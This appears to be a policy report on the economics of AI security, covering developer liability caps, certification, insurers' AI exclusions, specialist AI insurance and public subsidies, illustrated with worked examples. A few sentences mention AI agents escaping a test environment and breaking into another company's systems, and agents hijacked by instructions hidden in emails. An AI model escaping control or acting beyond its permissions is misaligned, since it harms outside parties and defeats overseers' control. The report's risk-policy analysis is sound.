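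Vellante and Case argue that the parties have to settle what an agent may do, who can stop it, who can later prove what happened and who pays. A customer controls the permissions and can switch the agent off, but much of the evidence about why the model acted as it did may be on the developer's servers.

Supervision also has limits. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one, a day's actions take nearly 42 hours to check, which is more than five people can do in a working day. Requiring approval only for actions that could do serious damage, such as large payments, makes more sense. The customer is best placed to identify those actions.

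### What the contracts leave with the customer

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects companies to keep dividing AI risk mainly by contract. Developers write most of these contracts.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side can generally recover more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Neither can claim for lost profits, revenue or data. These limits hold as far as the law allows, even if the developer was negligent and could have foreseen the damage. The customer takes the service "as is" and must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose.

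The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement contained the same 12-month cap. A replacement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), and *OpenAI Business Terms*, an undated ConductAtlas summary, gives the same cap. The 2025 agreement treated security failures slightly differently from other failures. If OpenAI broke its promises about security measures, a customer could claim for lost profits and other indirect losses, but only up to the cap. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

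Customers have even less protection when they try new features. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to the lower of $1,000 or 12 months' fees. Google Cloud's *Service terms* limit its liability for pre-release products to the lower of $25,000 or the ordinary cap. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services.

When each contract in a chain of companies caps liability at 12 months' fees, the limits compound. Suppose a software firm pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model, uses it to build a booking assistant, and sells the assistant to 100 clinics for $10,000 a year each. A flaw in the model then exposes patient records and costs each clinic $50,000, or $5 million in total. The clinics can recover at most $1 million from the software firm, which can recover at most $200,000 from the developer.

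| Party | Loss it bears | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0.2 million | 4% |
| Software firm | $0.8 million | 16% |
| Clinics | $4.0 million | 80% |

These are the best possible results for the clinics and the software firm, because they assume both win their claims. In the worked example, a firm that bears less than 10% of a loss spends nothing on preventing it. Real developers have other reasons to take care. For example, one flaw could hit all their customers at once, and the capped liabilities could then add up to a year's revenue. The cap most weakens a developer's incentive to take care when a failure hurts a few customers badly.

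Software firms pass AI developers' terms on to their clients. IPsoft's *Generative AI* terms require clients to follow Google's and Anthropic's conditions, and apply IPsoft's own liability limits to the AI features. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that bind clients to whatever version of Anthropic's terms is current.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that much of the risk falls on small businesses and consumers, who are least able to bear it. Some insurers are also removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies, so the clinics might have no cover for their $4 million.

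Developers accept some of their customers' legal risk through indemnities, which are promises to pay if somebody else sues. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that its use of the model infringes intellectual property, and the 12-month cap does not apply to this promise. OpenAI offers a similar indemnity but withdraws it if the customer ignored the relevant safety features. Google Cloud expects customers to follow responsible AI practices in return for its indemnity. A developer could cover some security failures on similar conditions, such as requiring the customer to have restricted an agent's permissions.

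The indemnities don't currently cover security. CSIS lists bodily injury, fraud, cyberattacks and the actions of autonomous agents among the harms they exclude. Customers also have to indemnify developers. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, if an outsider sued OpenAI over an application a customer had built, the customer had to pay OpenAI's costs and damages, with no cap.

Outsiders have not signed these contracts, so a cap does not stop them from suing. CSIS points to *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case against a hiring software company rather than an AI model developer. The company in the middle may therefore owe its users and the public far more than it can recover from the developer.

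CSIS also gives a defence of the caps. Developers cannot yet estimate their own risks, so it is hard to expect them to take on their customers' risks too. A developer that covered everything would also have to raise prices for everybody, so customers with low-risk uses, such as writing birthday greetings, would help pay for mistakes in riskier settings such as hospitals.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, concluded that the law in England and Wales gives businesses and individuals "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. The taskforce, by contrast, thinks existing law can resolve most disputes. Both could be right, since the law can settle a dispute clearly and still leave the customer with the loss.

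### Why buyers may not reward good security

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how quality falls when buyers cannot judge it. Used-car sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers do not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

The same could happen in AI security. Suppose a safer model costs its developer $11,000 more per customer each year and saves the customer $20,000 in losses. Selling it would leave them better off by $9,000 together. But every developer says its model is safe, and a customer who thinks half of these claims are true will pay only $10,000 more. The developer would lose $1,000 a year on each customer, so it withdraws the safer model. Once customers notice that fewer of the claims are true, the next careful developer will find it even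 harder to get a fair price.

Certification could make this market work. If an auditor charges 2 per customer, the safer model costs 13 extra to supply, and a buyer who fully trusts the certificate will pay up to 20 more. An imperfect auditor can be good enough. Suppose half of the models that developers submit are safe, and the auditor passes all of those and 20% of the unsafe ones. Five out of six certified models are then safe, so buyers will pay up to about 16.7 more, which still covers the extra 13. But if the auditor passes 80% of the unsafe models, buyers will pay at most 11.1 more, and developers will again stop supplying the safer model.

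Lax certification can be worse than useless. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certification company, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to check the sites, and dubious sites had a lot to gain from looking respectable.

AI developers already pay for some audits. Anthropic offers buyers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let a customer request its latest audit report once a year, in confidence. These reports help customers judge whether a developer protects their data, but they are little help in judging whether its model will follow instructions in a malicious email. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

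Small customers might want to share the cost of an independent test. Google Cloud's terms make this harder, because they let customers run benchmark tests of Google's services but don't let customers have a third party run them. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems against common standards, mainly to help insurers, but buyers could also use the results.

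A developer could also show confidence in its model by accepting more liability. Suppose customers in the example expect to lose 30 a year with an unsafe model and 10 with a safe one. Covering those losses would cost a careless developer 30, while a careful one would spend 21, including the 11 it spends on safety. The careful developer could charge 25 extra for a model with full cover, and its rival could not match that price without losing money.

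With full cover, the customer would have little reason to supervise its agents. This is probably the best argument for some kind of cap. But a cap well above 12 months' fees could still leave the customer with part of every loss, giving both sides a reason to be careful.

### Security as a paid extra

Vendors sometimes sell security features separately from the product. Microsoft used to charge extra for detailed audit logs, which record who opened which emails. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included these logs. Customers with cheaper licences did not have them.

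Senator Ron Wyden compared Microsoft's pricing to selling a car and then charging extra for seat belts and airbags. In July 2023, after talks with the US cybersecurity agency, Microsoft said it would give customers many of the detailed logs at no extra cost. It also started keeping standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

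Charging for an extra is reasonable when only the buyer benefits from it, but the State Department's logs helped expose an attack on 21 other organisations. The weakness was also in Microsoft's own systems, so customers were paying to detect a failure they could not have prevented. Some customers that need logs cannot afford them, which is one reason to subsidise security tools for poorer organisations.

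A customer without logs cannot review what its AI agent did. OpenAI's *Service terms* mention access to logs for administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, but not for those of ChatGPT Business. Business customers may still have logs, but a buyer should check before giving an agent access to anything valuable.

### When one customer's neglect exposes others

In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal explain that an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag from a careless airline. Companies whose AI agents exchange messages face a similar risk, because a criminal who hijacks a supplier's agent can use it to send harmful instructions to the agents of every company that trusts the supplier.

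Consider two companies that would each lose 100 in a break-in. Without protection, a company has a 10% chance each year that criminals break in directly. Protection costs 9 and removes this risk, but it does not stop attacks that arrive through the other company. If the other company has no protection, there is a 20% chance of such an attack. Each company can suffer the loss only once a year, so its expected yearly cost is:

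| | Other company has protection | Other company has none |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys protection | 9 | 9 + 20 = 29 |
| Company does not | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 |

Each company is better off buying protection only if the other buys it too. If both buy it, they pay 18 in total. If neither does, they expect to lose 56, yet neither gains by buying first. A firm commitment by one company would be enough to get the other to buy. Kunreuther and Heal showed that in larger groups, too, persuading a few members to invest can sometimes lead all the others to do so.

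The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) models a harsher "weakest link" case, in which the security of a shared system depends only on the member who makes the least effort. When everyone's efforts add up instead, the member with the most to gain does the work and the others free-ride. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins similarly warns companies that buy AI that good internal policies offer limited protection against a supplier's failures.

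Varian's model fits the worked example with a small change. Suppose a hospital and its supplier share a system, and the yearly chance of harm depends on whichever spends less on security. A break-in would cost the hospital 700 million and the supplier 300 million. The supplier is willing to spend 11.0 million. The hospital would like both to spend 19.5 million, but spending more than 11.0 million on its own would not help, because criminals would come in through the supplier. Both therefore spend at most 11.0 million, although the best amount for the two together is 16.1 million each. The hospital could gain by paying for some of the supplier's security, or by refusing to deal with the supplier until it improves.

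### Can large buyers set terms for everyone?

One answer to these problems is that a few large customers can demand better security and everyone else will benefit. In 2004, the US Air Force combined its Microsoft contracts and used the purchase to get Windows computers with safer settings already in place. In 2007, the White House told federal agencies to adopt standard secure settings for Windows, and software makers had to show that their products worked with them. Microsoft also changed its logging policy for ordinary customers after the US government became a victim.

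Procurement requirements can also improve security at the least secure firms in a supply chain. In November 2025, the US Defense Department began adding cybersecurity certification requirements to new contracts, and contractors must pass them on to subcontractors that handle the same sensitive information. A small parts maker that would otherwise spend too little on security then has to improve or lose the work.

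There is less evidence that large buyers can change AI developers' contracts. Trowers & Hamlins thinks they have more leverage than small buyers, but CSIS reports that they routinely accept terms they would refuse from any other vendor. Only a handful of companies sell frontier models, and a buyer that rejects their terms has to go without. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, however, predicts that customer demand will produce more detailed liability clauses over time, as happened with data protection.

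A better contract for one buyer does not automatically help the others. Under a version of Anthropic's terms for US government buyers, federal agencies need to follow only federal law in meeting their data-processing duties, which does not help a private clinic. Improvements to a product's safety reach other buyers more easily, because maintaining one version is usually cheaper for a vendor than maintaining two.

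Public buyers could agree on standard clauses, and the EU has published model clauses for buying AI. *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, by Sanchez-Graells, quotes the European Commission's warning that the version drafted before the AI Act became law contains no conditions on liability. Each public buyer that used it had to negotiate liability terms itself.

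## The case for making insurers carry and price the risk

A company that can't recover an AI loss from the developer may be able to insure against it. Supporters of this approach expect insurers to check companies' security as well as pay claims. An insurer that would have to pay for a break-in has good reason to inspect a company's defences before covering it, charge less if they are strong, and refuse cover if they are very weak. Legal scholars call this "regulation by insurance", because the insurer does some of the work of a government inspector.

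Insurers have worked to reduce risks in other fields. Fire insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and CSIS describes it as one of the two main bodies that write the model codes state and local governments use as the basis for their fire and building rules. Since 1959, car insurers have funded an institute whose crash tests have shaped car design.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains how insurers can profit from making their customers safer. An insurer that does so can offer lower premiums and take customers from its rivals. It also keeps whatever it saves by preventing claims on policies it has already sold. AI start-ups have a reason to accept inspections too, because proof of insurance may reassure corporate clients that cannot judge the product themselves.

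An insurer may also pay for research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a method of detecting hijacked agents would cost $12 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in expected losses (invented figures). None of the five would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered them all would save $20 million. The argument is weaker if each developer has a different insurer. Partly for this reason, Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the leading developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders).

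Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and would benefit if governments took his advice, though he finished the research before he joined.

### Trout's model

Trout's 2025 paper models when insurance reduces harm. It starts from an ideal world in which well-informed, rational firms bear all the harm they cause and therefore take the best amount of care, which is $23.0 million in the worked example.

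Trout then adds "background distortions", which push care away from the best amount. They include competition, overconfidence, the hope of a government bailout, and being judgment-proof, which means owning too little to pay for the harm one might cause. A firm with assets of 300 can lose only 300 in an accident that costs 1,000, so it spends 11.0 on care.

Insurance makes this worse at first, through moral hazard. With full cover at a flat premium, the firm stops spending on care, so the insurer has to charge 100 to break even.

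The insurer can get the firm to take more care again through inspections, conditions and prices, which Trout calls insurance's "regulatory effect". In the best case, the insurer can verify everything the firm spends and charge a premium equal to the expected loss. The firm then spends 23.0 and pays a premium of 10.

Real insurers see only part of what a firm does, so when better care lowers the expected loss, the premium may fall by only a fraction r of that amount. The firm then spends as much on care as if it bore a fraction r of the loss itself, and it spends nothing if r is 10% or less.

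| Insurance for a firm that owns 300 | Spending on care | Yearly chance of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 3.3% | 33.3 |
| Full cover, flat premium | 0 | 10.0% | 100.0 |
| Full cover, r = 20% | 6.9 | 5.0% | 50.0 |
| Full cover, r = 50% | 16.1 | 2.0% | 20.0 |
| Full cover, r = 100% | 23.0 | 1.0% | 10.0 |

Trout's "net regulatory effect" is the difference between care with insurance and care without it. In this example, insurance makes the firm safer if the premium reflects more than 30% of the reduction in risk, and more dangerous if it reflects less. Insurers can improve care only where some other problem has already made it too low. A firm that could pay the full 1,000 would already spend 23.0 on care, so an insurer could at best leave that unchanged.

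The firm that owns 300 has little reason to buy full cover, because its costs are 21.0 without insurance and would be 33.0 with full cover at an exact price. It will probably stay uninsured unless a client or a law requires cover, which is why Trout supports compulsory cover for catastrophes.

Liability insurance also covers only losses for which the policyholder is legally liable. If a food company cannot sue a developer for its lost sales, the developer's insurer will not have to pay for them and has no reason to charge for the risk. Making insurers pay is therefore only partly an alternative to making developers pay.

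Trout expects insurers to help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose product keeps failing them. His paper gives the example of an AI model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, though they did far less damage than in his example. Nobody will insure a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital. "Insurers will never replace the police," Trout writes. But the hospital's insurer can still require it to fix known flaws quickly.

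### Deductibles, conditions and crude prices

If an insurer can't set an exact premium, it can leave part of the loss with the policyholder through a deductible, the amount the policyholder pays before the insurance begins. With a flat premium, the firm in the example spends 11.0 if the deductible is 300, which is 30% of the loss, and nothing if the deductible is 100 or less.

A deductible works only if the firm can pay it. The firm that owns 300 could not pay a deductible of 500, so a deductible alone cannot make it spend more than the 11.0 it would have spent without insurance. To get it to spend more, the insurer has to look at what the firm is doing.

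The insurer could, for example, refuse to cover the firm unless it takes certain precautions. If the insurer can verify all 23.0 of spending on precautions, this works as well as an exact premium. But suppose it can verify only 8.0, because it can check who has access to the model but not whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. With a flat premium, the firm would take only the precautions that the insurer can check, and the expected loss would be about 45. Adding a deductible of 300 would bring the firm's spending back up to 11.0.

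An insurer can also refuse a claim if the firm broke the policy's conditions. This threat encourages care, but a refusal may hurt the victims more than the firm. If the insurer refuses to pay for a loss of 1,000, the victims can collect at most 300 from the firm.

Trout argues that even crude prices help. An insurer that ignores precautions and charges by company size or scale of deployment will still charge more to a developer that deploys more, which discourages reckless expansion. But crude prices also discourage some worthwhile projects. In the example, a premium that doesn't vary with care has to be 100. With proper care, the model's total cost is 33.0, so a model that earned 60 would be worth releasing, but a premium of 100 would make it unprofitable.

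Insurers want to reduce claims, which isn't quite the same as reducing harm. Trout admits that good lawyers may cost an insurer less than good security. He therefore prefers liability without proof of fault, because it gives lawyers less to dispute. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes firms safer.

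### Insurers remove AI from ordinary policies

For years, ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they did not mention AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". An insurer that has never asked about AI can't charge careful users less, so businesses get full or partial cover at a flat premium, with no discount as an incentive to take care.

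In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, published forms that exclude generative AI. Insurers have been able to add them to policies since January 2026, but do not have to. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three forms for general liability policies, the basic cover for harm that a business does to others:

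| Form | Cover it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or finished work |

"Arising out of" is a broad phrase. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the builder may have no cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a still broader exclusion, for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff asserts that AI was involved.

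Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. These are regulatory records, so the count doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for instance, obtained the option to exclude AI but told CSIS's sources that it had no current plans to use that option.

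State regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

Many policyholders may not have noticed that AI exclusions are spreading. In early 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 business customers in six countries. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Some were probably right at the time but could lose that cover at their next renewal. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says most companies have not bought a separate AI policy (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies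 Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

CSIS reports that in July 2026 ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents too. A cyber policy may cover the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, and so might not cover those of a rogue agent.

CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of business policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Geneva Association adapted it from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the current exclusions existed. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI. For example, employment policies aren't meant to cover product recalls.

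### Specialist AI insurance

A small market has grown to fill these gaps. Munich Re has sold aiSure, a policy on the performance of AI systems, since 2018. Its experts examine a customer's system and agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. It covers the customer's own losses without anyone having to sue first. Munich Re bases the price on the measured error rate, so aiSure's premium is the closest on the market to the exact premium in Trout's model. But an error rate in normal use may be a poor predictor of how the system performs when a criminal attacks it.

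Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's of London insurers, covers legal costs and damages when a model generates false information, performs worse than expected or breaks regulations. Its limit is $25 million per customer. In January 2026, Testudo launched a policy that pays out when somebody sues a medium-sized or large company that uses generative AI. CFC, an established specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing products in June 2026.

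AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer, and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs is one of its policyholders. AIUC combines this insurance with audits against a security and safety standard it wrote, AIUC-1. This is fairly pure regulation by insurance. The arrangement gives AIUC some reason to be strict, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage.

AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policies that covers, among other things, attacks that corrupt a model's training data. According to the Geneva Association, it is mainly for companies that develop their own generative models and may not help those that use ChatGPT. This limit is understandable, since a company can show an insurer how it trained its own model but not how OpenAI trained one, yet it leaves out most of the customers who need cover.

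The start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that sees each action as it happens could adjust its terms far more often than one that sends a questionnaire every year. Harbor would need backing from much larger insurers to cover a serious loss.

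Low limits restrict how much any of these policies can encourage firms to prevent disasters. Suppose the firm in the worked example buys $50 million of cover against its loss of $1,000 million. The insurer expects to pay out $5 million a year if the firm spends nothing on care, and $0.5 million if it spends $23.0 million. Even a perfectly informed insurer could therefore offer a discount of only $4.5 million for $23.0 million of care. A certificate that wins new clients might be worth more to the firm than the discount.

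### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025, the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI. The first five concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk, the next two whether it can sell cover on acceptable terms, and the last two whether law and society will allow it.

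| Criterion | What insurers look for | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | An untested system may fail systematically |
| Maximum possible loss (fails) | The insurer could pay the largest claim | One flaw can affect many customers |
| Average loss (fails) | Typical claims are moderate | Lawsuits and fines can be very large |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate the risk | There is little history so far |
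| Information asymmetry (fails) | The insurer knows roughly what the buyer knows | It can't easily check models or safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | Prices cover losses and buyers can afford them | Uncertainty makes cover expensive for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits are high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
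| Legal permissibility | The law on cover and liability is clear | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

CSIS gives two different counts of these results. Its summary and detailed discussion list three criteria as failing, five as under strain and one as in good shape. Its key judgements list three as failing and all the others as at risk, with loss frequency in place of average loss among the failures. The detailed discussion identifies the failures correctly. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang 2025), the association's own summary of its findings, highlights the same three: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. According to the full report, AI losses are also expected to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term. Whether five or six other criteria are under strain matters less, because the ratings are, in the report's words,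 "inherently subjective".

The maximum possible loss is probably the hardest of the three to fix. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, an insurer that covers them all expects to pay for ten losses a year, or $100 million, and will hardly ever pay for more than 20. If the companies all use the same model and a flaw in it hits them together, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

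To pay its claims in that year, the insurer needs access to nearly $10 billion of extra money. If investors want 5% a year for risking that money, yearly premiums rise by about $500 million, or five times the expected loss. Many companies would refuse to pay so much, and excluding the risk from coverage starts to look sensible. Better information about each customer would not solve this problem, although it would help an insurer avoid covering too many users of one model.

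The evidence on average losses is less convincing. CSIS says that one kind of failure, an AI confidently producing false content, has cost from 812 Canadian dollars, for Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic. But Anthropic's settlement was about pirated books. In another of CSIS's examples, criminals used a deepfake to defraud the engineering firm Arup of $25 million. An insurer would price these risks separately, and the losses from each probably vary less than the losses across all of them.

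Insurers seem to know very little about how their customers use AI. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, quoted by CSIS, described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and found that they collect little data on it. Adverse selection may also be a problem, since firms in the Geneva Association's survey that had already suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, the security questions insurers already ask would miss most of the risk.

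Trout thinks people make too much of the missing data, since every new risk lacks a history. Testers can attack a live AI model cheaply. Early nuclear insurers couldn't test reactors that way, yet in the 1970s they estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The estimate in the latest government report had been one in 20,000 years. The comparison is encouraging, but reactors change slowly, while an insurer that tests an AI model in January may be covering a different one by June. Trout considers this speed a more serious problem than the missing data.

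### Exclusions, adoption and care

CSIS worries mainly that exclusions will slow the spread of AI. It argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited", and cites the oil tankers that stopped carrying Iranian crude in 2012 after sanctions cut off their insurance. But nearly all major oil ports required tankers to have that insurance, whereas a builder can usually keep using AI without cover unless a client insists on it. Some clients will, since businesses routinely ask their suppliers for proof of insurance.

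AI adoption has continued so far. Rosanes cites a survey by the software company ServiceTitan in which 38% of commercial contractors reported a measurable effect of AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Exclusions spread through contractors' policies over roughly the same period. They could still deter adoption, because many of the contractors may not yet know about them, and few will have had a claim refused.

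CSIS does not blame the insurers, and Lyons also considers their response rational. He notes that one badly adjusted AI camera on a production line can let through thousands of faulty products before anyone checks, and each may lead to a claim. An insurer that guessed at a price for covering such losses could run out of money to pay claims for fires and car accidents.

Exclusions could also make some companies more careful. Under silent cover, the firm in the worked example bears none of the loss and spends nothing on care. After an exclusion, it would spend 11.0 if it had assets of 300, and 23.0 if it could pay the whole loss. But a firm that doesn't know about the exclusion will still spend nothing, and its victims will no longer have an insurer to pay them.

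A small firm may also avoid a useful AI tool because one unlikely accident could bankrupt it. Insurance is supposed to handle this kind of risk, but according to Rosanes, no state-regulated product yet replaces the cover that contractors are losing. The Geneva Association found that more than two thirds of firms would pay at least 10% more for AI cover, though it warns that this figure is suspiciously high. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would pay that much.

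John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants insurers to be more selective about which AI risks they exclude. He said in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An insurer could, for example, keep covering a builder's faulty AI estimate, which resembles the human errors it already prices, and exclude only flaws that affect thousands of customers at once. Those customers would then have to find someone else to cover the larger loss.

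## The case for public money

Some security measures benefit people who did not pay for them. If one developer finds and publishes a way to stop AI agents from following instructions hidden in emails, every other developer can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call something like this a public good. Companies supply too little of it because each would rather wait for another to pay, so governments often pay instead, as they do for street lighting and basic science.

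Trout distinguishes between improving established safety methods and exploring new ones. Developers have already put a lot of work into methods that improve the products they sell. Exploratory research, such as designing AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe, costs a lot up front and may help rivals as much as the company that funds it. Insurers will not fund it either if it is unrelated to the products they cover. Trout hopes that compulsory insurance would pay for some safety research, but he still considers public grants "essential".

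Car theft is one of the few areas where researchers have measured how much one person's security helps others. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had a transmitter, so each transmitter made stealing any car riskier. In central cities, every three transmitters prevented about one theft a year, but buyers got less than a tenth of the benefit. In the worked example, a firm that got so small a share of the benefit from its own precautions would not take any.

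Protection that criminals can see may just send them elsewhere. In Mexico, some new Ford models came with the LoJack tracking device in some states but not in others. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that thefts of the protected cars fell by about half, but some of the thefts moved to other states. For the same reason, public money probably does more good when it repairs software used by every hospital than when it makes one hospital a harder target than the next.

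### Guarding model weights against foreign states

A foreign state that steals a company's model weights can use the model for hacking or weapons research. The company loses part of its commercial lead, but its home country may lose a military advantage, and people anywhere could be harmed. National defence is the textbook public good, so the state has a strong reason to pay part of the cost of preventing such a theft.

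Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level should be enough to stop a certain kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Well-funded criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
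| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

SL5 is much harder to reach than SL4. RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand an attack by about 100 people with a budget of up to $10 million, while SL5 is meant to withstand one by about 1,000 people with up to $1 billion.

Customers have little reason to pay for SL5. If a foreign government copies the model behind a clinic's booking assistant, the assistant still works and the patients' records may be untouched. Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving writes in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that there can be a "large gap" between what the market demands and SL5. Chaver likes the idea of more security start-ups, but start-ups have to make what customers will buy.

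Jeffrey, the director of the non-profit Palisade Research, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most AI labs were then between SL2 and SL3. Commercial incentives might get some of them to SL4, but probably not to SL5, which could take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget. A company that paid this much would fall behind rivals that did not. A third of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 is about $1.7 billion. This figure is only a rough guide, because the fraction is a guess and AI budgets have grown since.

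Public money does not guarantee good security. Jeffrey notes that Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors, and took 22 million personnel records from the US government. But a government can also give a developer things that are hard to buy, such as intelligence about who is trying to break in.

### Matching grants

The form of a subsidy can matter as much as its size. Consider the firm in the worked example that bears 30% of a loss of 1,000 (all amounts are in millions of dollars). It spends 11.0 on care, although 23.0 would be best for society. If the government pays 70% of whatever the firm spends, the firm minimises

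0.3c + 30·e^(−c/10)

The slope is zero where 0.3 = 3·e^(−c/10), so e^(−c/10) = 1/10 and the firm spends 23.0. The firm pays 6.9 of this and the public pays 16.1.

The grant works because its rate equals the share of the loss that falls on other people. The firm pays 30% of the cost of care and 30% of the expected loss, so it pays 30% of society's total cost, c + 100·e^(−c/10). The level of spending that minimises the total therefore also minimises the firm's share.

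Now suppose the government gives the firm the same 16.1 as a lump sum that it must spend on care. Once the firm has spent this, its own expected loss is 6.0, and another million spent on care would reduce that loss by about 0.6. The firm therefore adds nothing, and total spending is 16.1. The government has paid 16.1 to increase care by 5.1, because its money has replaced the 11.0 that the firm used to spend. Earmarking the money does not prevent this, because the firm can spend the whole grant on care and still cut its own budget.

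A matching grant can be too generous. At a 90% rate, the firm would spend 34.0, and the last 11.0 of that would prevent only 6.7 of expected loss.

A grant can also be too small to achieve anything, especially if protection is useless until it is complete, as may be true of SL5. Suppose complete protection costs 60 and would save the firm 30. The firm would refuse a 40% grant, which leaves it to pay 36, but accept a 70% grant, which leaves it to pay 18. A government that starts with a small subsidy to see whether it works could wrongly conclude that subsidies do not work.

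### Tax credits

A tax credit is similar to a matching grant, but companies claim it through their tax returns. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel propose using tax policy to make AI safer in *Racing to Safety* (2024), and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has taken up the idea for AI security in particular. One attraction is that officials don't have to choose which projects to fund. However, an ordinary credit is worth little to a company that makes no profit, so the government might have to pay it in cash. OpenAI, for example, lost about $5 billion in 2024, according to a report that Trout cites.

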